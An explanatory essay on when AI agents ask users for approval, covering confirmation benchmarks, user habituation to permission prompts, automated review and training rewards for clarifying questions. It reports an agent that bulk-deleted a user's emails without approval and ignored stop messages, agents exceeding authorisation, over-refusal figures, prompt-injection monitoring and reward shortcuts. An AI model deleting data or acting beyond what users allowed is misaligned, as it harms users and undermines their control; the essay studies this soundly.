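OpenAI has published confirmation scores for several generations of its agents:

| Agent or model | Test | Score |
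|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Relevant actions in general | 91.0% |
| | Financial transactions | 100.0% |
| | High-stakes communications | 99.9% |
| | Changes to permissions, such as access to a document | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Financial transactions | 100% |
| | High-stakes communications | 98% |
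| | General confirmation | 94% |

OpenAI gives a task count only for Operator. The Operator and ChatGPT agent scores measure recall, the share of needed confirmations that the agent requested. OpenAI believes the 91.0% score understates the agent's performance because many of the apparent failures were evaluation errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the same general score, which covers ordinary cases, for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.2.

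OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

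That estimate seems to assume very attentive users. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time and the user catches 30% of the errors, confirmations prevent about 28% of the harm. A user who saw that the agent was about to set the medication reminder but didn't read the date would miss the error.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured outcomes instead. It placed models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and other applications, and made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task could still be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must get the user's approval:

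| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
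| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model, especially for transactions, and a small one to Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so small differences, such as Astra's slight rise in misdirected data, may be due to chance.

These results also suggest that the near-perfect confirmation scores may not carry over to difficult cases. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on financial transactions, while its successor made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant runs even with the policy. The models and tests differ, but an agent can reliably ask before an obvious purchase and still spend money without authorisation when the situation is confusing.

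### Whether anyone counted needless prompts

None of the scores in these two tables penalizes asking too often. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions to book a room and only the last needs approval. If it asks before every action, its recall is 100% but its precision is about 3%. The same agent would do very well in the workplace test, as long as the user refused the harmful actions.

OpenAI did measure excessive caution in Operator's refusals. On a standard test of harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added a category for unnecessary requests to its tests on representative prompts. A similar measure for computer use, reported beside recall, would show whether an agent had become better at judging when to be cautious or just more cautious overall.

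The separate checks have had more balanced tests. Operator's monitor for prompt injection caught 99% of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34%). At this rate, if false alarms occurred independently, about 15% of tasks with 50 harmless screens would have at least one. If one screen in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 23% of the monitor's warnings would be genuine.

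OpenAI also tested whether Auto-review for dots missed harmful actions and whether it raised false alarms. For the first test, researchers edited records of OpenAI employees' agents so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had approved it. They made 30 such cases in each of six categories. For the second, they replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how many Auto-review denied. Some of those denials may have been correct, so the denial rate is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Auto-review was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is also when asking the user would be most useful.

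### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had deleted emails without approval. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to.

This had worked on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

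Yue said this happened because the real inbox was too large. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when a long task produces too much text, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. This process is called compaction. According to Yue, the summary left out the instruction to wait. The model then had a task about clearing an inbox, tools that could delete emails, and no sign that it needed permission.

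This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it comes from Yue, not from an independent investigation. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. The reply is poor evidence that the instruction was still in the prompt when the deletions began, because Yue's question had just repeated it.

The small inbox was a poor test because it never filled the context window. The instruction stayed in context throughout, so the agent's success in following it didn't show what would happen after compaction.

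A safer design would keep the rule where summarizing the conversation can't remove it. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions that software supplies to the model separately from the conversation. That makes the policy less likely to disappear, although the model still has to follow it. A stronger safeguard is software that withholds the delete command until the user approves, because it works even if the model has lost the instruction. Yue's request required only reading and labeling emails, so OpenClaw could also have been given permission to do those things but not to delete emails.

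Yue's messages from the phone failed for a related reason. They gave the agent more text to read, but Yue needed a control that stopped the program.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgment

The OpenClaw case is a good argument for fixed rules. A user who knows that an agent will always ask before deleting anything can plan around that, and a tester can check whether it does. If software enforces the rule, it still applies when a web page persuades the agent to ignore it or the agent forgets an instruction. Developers can also revise a written rule quickly. OpenAI says it supplies its confirmation policy as text, instead of relying on training alone, partly for this reason and partly so that developers can adapt the policy to their own products.

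But fixed rules don't account for context. A rule that requires approval for every purchase applies equally to a $1 stamp and a $2,000 flight, even though a question about the stamp would bother the user more than a wrong purchase. Rules also miss harms that their writers didn't foresee. Operator removed email labels in bulk, which was hard to undo, but a list limited to purchases, messages and deletions would not have covered that action.

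A model with good judgment can handle both cases. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra without the policy had bad outcomes 3.4% of the time, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy. Better training therefore did more than adding written rules to a less careful model. But this only partly compares judgment with fixed rules, because in both conditions the model decided whether an action fell under the policy. The tests didn't compare either model with software that blocks every payment until the user approves it.

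The usual answer is to combine rules with the model's judgment, so that the model can ask for confirmation when the rules don't require it but can't skip a confirmation they do require. A spending limit makes a rule about purchases less crude. If the user sets the limit on the payment card, the bank can enforce it without understanding what the agent clicked.

Someone still has to decide whether the user can waive the minimum. OpenAI's adversarial tests of dots included cases in which a user had told the agent to work entirely alone and never ask permission. Testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation policy and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. The software for dots also gives that policy higher priority than Codex does. This may irritate a user who wants no interruptions,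 but a user who says "never ask" at the start of a task is unlikely to have foreseen every request that might later arrive in a stranger's email.

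## How people respond to requests for approval

A confirmation request makes an agent safer only if the user stops harmful actions. To do that, the user must read the prompt, understand what the agent is about to do, recognise that it is a bad idea and be willing to say no. If a user does each of these 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will stop only about 41% of harmful actions, even if the agent asks about every one.

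### What a 97% approval rate proves

People who use Claude Code approve nearly everything it asks about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the period for either figure.

Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through reflexively, but the rate alone can't show this. If one in 100 proposed commands is harmful, a careful user who rejects it and two unnecessary ones approves 97%, and so does a careless user who approves it and rejects three harmless ones. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

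To tell these users apart, someone has to plant a harmful command and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers had less to lose than most users, because they weren't working on their own code. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even so, the setting probably doesn't fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

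### Whether people read the prompt

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee said checking requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

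Many users also turn prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

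### Habituation

Habituation is the tendency to pay less and less attention to a repeated prompt. A habituated user has clicked "Allow" on the same box so many times that they no longer take in the words. This is different from deciding to trust an agent, because the user hasn't weighed anything up.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the research on inattention to approval requests, which began long before there were AI agents. Few people paid attention to the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, and even fewer understood them well enough to make an informed choice. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looks like familiar boilerplate. This suggests that people can respond automatically to a prompt that looks familiar, even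 when its content is new. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of security warnings depends strongly on their design, so inattention isn't inevitable.

Anthropic's test fits this account. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. If the decline is real, a prompt is worth less late in a session. At a 5% catch rate, asking someone to confirm the $200 room in Springfield costs more than it saves.

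*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation over a longer period, in reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The study followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review over the same span.

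Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on if the code has improved, and the agents received updates during that time. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which counts against improved code as the explanation, although experience and date are hard to separate because they increase together. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish habituation from trust that the agents had earned.

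### Whether people can tell a bad action

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. Approving the command "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever is in that file to run, even though the command looks routine. In 31 of the 290 reports of file problems, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to their files.

People also miss errors when they have plenty of time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still handed in faulty code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements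 at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user's confidence after checking is therefore a poor guide to whether they would have caught an error.

Participants who caught the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and reviewing code differs from approving a command, but people usually answer a permission prompt in seconds, much less time than either group spent on the task.

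People find deliberate deception even harder to spot. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed.

### Whether people are willing to say no

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Yan made the actions easy to understand by having each prompt describe the action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient.

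People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the actions they had not requested. Of these 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user might be glad the agent offered to call the airport. It is harder to explain why a third of people would let an agent read their private messages for no stated purpose, though they may have been less protective of a simulated inbox than of their own.

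Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is much more likely than a single command to need changes, so differences in users' attention don't explain the whole gap. But plans are also less frequent, and users can compare them with what they wanted. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a browser agent on manipulative websites almost always examined its explicit requests for confirmation, such as those before placing an order, but often accepted its other choices without much thought.

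### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, between late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

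Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but at least part of the increase may have a less encouraging explanation. Users who have turned off approvals get no prompts to refuse, so they have to interrupt the agent to object. The experienced group may also differ from the beginners in other ways, since anyone who completes 750 sessions in a few months is an unusually heavy user.

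Interrupting works only if the user can react in time, which Crane couldn't do even while watching the PocketOS agent.

Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 sessions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify samples of its own stops and of people's interruptions:

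| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
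| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, people gave Claude information or corrections, some of which it might have obtained earlier by asking a good question. The data don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary.

### What users say they want

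In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. The participants normally used screen readers, which convert what is on the screen to speech or braille. They wanted the agent to explain what it planned to do and to check with them before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content, modifying files or changing settings. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

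Participants had good reason to be cautious, because the agent fully completed only 52.5% of the commands. A screen reader also presents information in sequence, so its user can't glance at a document to see what the agent has changed. Asking beforehand may therefore be more valuable to blind users than to people who can quickly inspect the result. The study was small, and some participants avoided giving the agent sensitive tasks such as banking, so it provides little evidence about how they would want an agent to handle payments.

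Sighted users have expressed similar wishes. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were happy to delegate routine steps but wanted to make important decisions themselves. They were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable products without asking, even though it asked before placing the order. They wanted a clarifying question before the choice as well as a confirmation at the end. Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study of when to check also preferred checks during the task.

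Being asked for approval doesn't necessarily protect people, even when they chose to be asked. Yan had one group write rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked them about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67%.

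### Fewer prompts, graded by stakes

One remedy for habituation is to ask less often. The agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and act freely there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. Permanent "always allow" rules also reduce prompts, but they let the agent do more without review.

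Asking less often doesn't guarantee that people will read the prompts that remain. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for participants who were asked about every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, participants had personally approved 133. Some of the difference in blocking rates may be due to who took part, because Yan recruited additional people for the rule-writing group without random assignment. A session of 18 actions may also be too short for habituation to set in, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who sees hundreds a day.

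Developers can also reserve prompts for high-stakes actions. Users seem ready to cooperate, since 77% of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people pay attention when a prompt is unusual and matters to them. However, none of these studies isolates the effect of limiting prompts this way, and the approach fails if the agent misjudges the stakes, as it might with a task that sounds harmless, such as renumbering pages.

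### Showing the consequence instead of the command

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people respond to approval requests. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but an ordinary prompt would not show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices the user wanted to keep private.

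Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
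| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design included a sentence saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Compared with the short description, this design more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the information around the consequence appeared to lower the share by about eight more percentage points, but the margin of error included no benefit.

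Every design would probably work less well in ordinary use than in this study, where half of the requests were harmful and participants made only 12 decisions. The extra reading time could also be a problem. If one request in 100 is harmful, the consequence design would add about 28 minutes per 100 requests compared with the short description, and would raise the chance of stopping the harmful one from 45% to 76%. The extra time is worthwhile if the harmful request would delete a company's database, but not if it would misfile a document. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few high-stakes actions.

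A clear summary can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with an older display, it helped the 12 participants find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

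### Undoing instead of asking

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can carry it out and let the user inspect the result. Anthropic lets Claude Code's automatic mode edit files within a project without a prompt or a safety check because developers can review the edits in version control. For other tasks, an agent could show a preview of the changes, or archive emails instead of deleting them, as OpenAI suggested.

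An undo button could replace many prompts. Anthropic reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by agents built on Claude appeared irreversible. But Claude made that classification from limited context, and an action that is reversible in principle may not be in practice. The user also has to notice the error while they can still reverse it, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most hidden faults even when they were looking at the code. No experiment described here directly compares an undo button with a prompt. The best argument for undo is that it doesn't take the user's attention when an action was fine.

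### Automated review

A second model can check routine actions so that users don't have to. In Anthropic's test, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%, and the review's performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Software developer Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to prompt injection.

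Automated review is less reliable when an action's acceptability depends on what the user has authorised. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's automated reviewer approved 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code submission hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

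If the reviewing model is unsure, it can pass the decision to the user, but the user may approve the action anyway. Yan tested this arrangement with a third group of participants. The reviewing model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

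## Training agents to judge when to ask

People and automated reviewers both let some bad actions through, so the agent's own judgment about when to stop matters. Much of that judgment comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The simplest score is whether the attempt succeeded.

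### Why training can favour guessing

Suppose an agent is training on a booking task that gives the town only as "Springfield", and it guesses the right one 60% of the time. A correct guess scores 1, the same as a correct booking after a question, so each lucky guess encourages more guessing. Over many attempts the average should still favour asking, because asking scores 1 and guessing averages 0.6. But if the training task has no user to answer and a question just ends the attempt, asking scores 0, and the agent learns never to ask.

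*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes CIGAsk, a method for training models that answer questions about financial tables. A simulated user was available throughout. When rewarded only for correct answers, the trained model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous queries. With extra rewards for asking well, it did so on 87.3% of them, and its answers also became more accurate.

Even with the reward for correct answers, asking was therefore a better choice than guessing, but the model didn't learn this in training. It had never asked a question in tests before reinforcement learning began, and a model that rarely asks has little chance to learn that asking works.

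In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues argue that current training rewards task completion and human preferences, and that neither reward penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. They don't test this on any commercial model's training, so whether it explains the behaviour of commercial agents is conjecture. Products also discourage questions through their instructions, which are separate from the training reward.

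Scale Labs reports a result that fits the conjecture. The best models solved about 50% of a set of coding tasks when they got all the instructions at once, but only 25% when a simulated user revealed them gradually. Training on tasks without users could cause this gap, but so could the extra difficulty of the gradual version, in which the user also asks for revisions and adds constraints.

### When a reward for questions is badly balanced

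An obvious remedy is to reward good questions directly, but the amounts matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 training tasks have a gap. An agent earns 1 point for asking about a gap, loses points for a needless question, and scores nothing if it doesn't ask. Its average score per task depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for a needless question | Always asks | Never asks | Asks only when there is a gap |
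|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

An agent that could tell which tasks call for a question would do best whatever the penalty. Early in training it can't, so it drifts towards always asking or never asking, whichever earns more reward. With a penalty of 0.1, it learns to ask every time, even though 80% of its questions are needless. With a penalty of 1, it learns never to ask, so it stops getting evidence about which questions are worthwhile. At 0.25, it gains nothing from either habit and can do better only by learning to recognise when information is missing.

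The penalty that trains an agent best may be wrong for its users. Suppose a question costs $2, and acting without asking has a 20% chance of a wrong guess that costs $20. An agent that can't tell which tasks are missing information should then ask every time, because not asking would cost $4 on average.

### Points for finding gaps

Elfeki and colleagues used the HiL-Bench tasks both to test models and to train one. In training, the agent earns 0.3 points for each question that targets a real gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or about a gap it has already closed. At the end, it also earns the fraction of the task's gaps that it found, up to 1 point. If a task has four gaps and the agent closes them all with four questions, it scores 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2.

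They didn't use Ask-F1 as the reward because it gives only one score for a whole attempt. They gave points for each question instead, so the model could learn which ones were good. However, this reward penalizes needless questions less than Ask-F1 does. Suppose a careful agent finds two of four gaps with two questions, while a talkative agent finds all four but also asks ten useless questions. The careful agent has the higher Ask-F1, 67% compared with 44%, but the talkative agent gets the higher training reward, 1.2 points compared with 1.1. In a task with four gaps, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap.

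The model was Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Elfeki and colleagues trained it separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each type. According to *HiL Bench*, a version of the paper on Scale AI's website, the results were:

| | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
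| Database tasks | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding tasks | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model's precision and recall both rose, so it wasn't just asking more often. The reward didn't depend on completing tasks, so the higher pass rates are good evidence that better questions helped. The improvement on coding tasks is small, though, about two tasks in 30.

Training on one type of task also improved the model's questions on the other. Judging by the paper's chart, Ask-F1 reached about 30% on database tasks after training on coding, and about 12% on coding tasks after training on databases. In each case, the gain was a little under half the gain from training on the type being tested.

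Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning habits specific to databases or code. But some of the transfer may have occurred because the model learned to expect gaps, since every task in both sets has several.

### Points for useful replies

CIGAsk has one reward for how to ask and another for when to ask, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer.

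The reward for how to ask works in four steps:

1. The model asks a question, and a simulated user replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer given the whole conversation.
3. The frozen copy estimates the probability again with the user's reply removed.
4. The model earns 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, within fixed limits.

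For example, a user might ask for an operating loss carryforward from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which year the user means, the reply might raise the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, which earns the model 0.3 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.42 points. If it asks "Could you provide more context?", the user may just repeat the request, which leaves the probability unchanged and earns no points.

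The reward for when to ask depends on whether the query is labeled ambiguous or clear. If it is labeled ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If it is labeled clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and is neither rewarded nor penalized for going ahead.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of about 15,000 training queries on financial tables and text. Only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous. They then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. In these results for the larger model, the answer score measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match:

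| Rewards added to the one for correct answers | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| How to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| When to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The reward for when to ask did the most to get the model to ask questions, and the reward for how to ask made those questions more useful. Without the reward for when to ask, the model was also about twice as likely to mishandle a question, for instance by writing the user's reply itself.

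Full CIGAsk training also made the model ask too often. It asked for clarification on 26% of clear queries, which are far more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, about 60% of the model's questions were needless. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, fewer than 20% of its questions were needless. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

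There is less evidence that the skill transfers. CIGAsk worked on two other sets of questions, but only after the researchers retrained the model on each. Without retraining, the model asked questions on 5.6% of the queries in one general-knowledge test and 9.4% in another, so it hadn't learned to ask about everything. It answered about as accurately as the original model. None of these tests required tools, so they don't show whether the model would ask well partway through a long task.

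### Points for learning the user's goal

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. The researchers left the agent unchanged and trained a separate "clarifier" model with only 1.7 billion parameters. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or does nothing.

The reward is the change in the probability the clarifier assigns to a written description of the user's true goal after it sees the user's reply. Doing nothing scores zero, and a question that lowers this probability scores below zero, so the reward can discourage asking even without a separate penalty for it.

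The training data came from 500 recorded runs of retail tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The researchers tested the clarifier on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a type that was not in its training data. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier nearly five times the size asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

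The gain was larger on the unfamiliar airline tasks (5.4 percentage points) than on the retail tasks (1.4 points). This suggests that the gain may transfer to unfamiliar tasks, but with only 50 airline tasks, 5.4 points is a difference of fewer than three tasks per agent.

These gains look modest partly because better questions couldn't have raised success rates much further. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and only 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start. Most of its remaining failures must have had causes other than missing information about the goal.

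A more serious limitation is that the clarifier steps in only after a tool call, so it can help the agent recover from a failed search but can't prevent a harmful first action. If the agent's first call pays for a non-refundable room, the clarifier asks the user only after the money is spent.

The clarifier also judged its own questions as it learned, whereas CIGAsk used a frozen copy of its model as the judge. CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 when the model in training did the judging instead. The clarifier's average reward still rose steadily, so self-scoring may not harm every method.

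### How models exploit an incomplete reward

If the simulated user were too helpful, the clarifier could learn to earn points by asking a generic question and letting the user reveal everything. Training therefore used a stricter simulated user, which gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask questions about software issues before a coding agent starts work. They considered rewarding it for the agent's success, but each set of questions would have required a full run of up to 30 steps. A failed run also wouldn't have shown which question was at fault. Their reward instead has four equally weighted parts, and each guards against a different shortcut:

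| What the reward checks | Shortcut it prevents |
|---|---|
| The issue doesn't already contain the answer | Turning a stated fact into a question, such as asking for an exit code that the user has given |
| The question is specific to this issue | Asking for the software version every time |
| The user could answer it | Asking about internal workings that the user can't see |
| The answer is likely to matter | Asking about whatever users most often leave out |

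It also matters that the redundancy check comes before the answerability check. A question about a fact already in the issue is easy for the user to answer, so it would score well on answerability if the redundancy check hadn't already rejected it.

A coding agent resolved 36.8% of 250 issues with CLARITI's questions, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% when given the full issue. It resolved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue, while CLARITI asked 3.0. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the check for whether users could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, 2 points above the rate without questions.

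### Prompts and a second agent

Developers can also improve an agent's questions without changing the model. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents. One monitored a coding task for missing information, while the other explored the files and edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of a set of incompletely described software issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask.

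*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, reports that an agent that couldn't ask questions resolved 54.8% of the issues, while one with the full issues resolved 70.4%. The pair therefore closed almost all of that gap without any training.

The pair was also good at recognising when it didn't need help. It asked no questions on 31.2% of the issues and resolved 76.9% of those. The agent that couldn't ask resolved 77.6% of the same issues, so questions probably wouldn't have helped much there. The implied success rate on the remaining issues was about 44% without questions and 66% with them.

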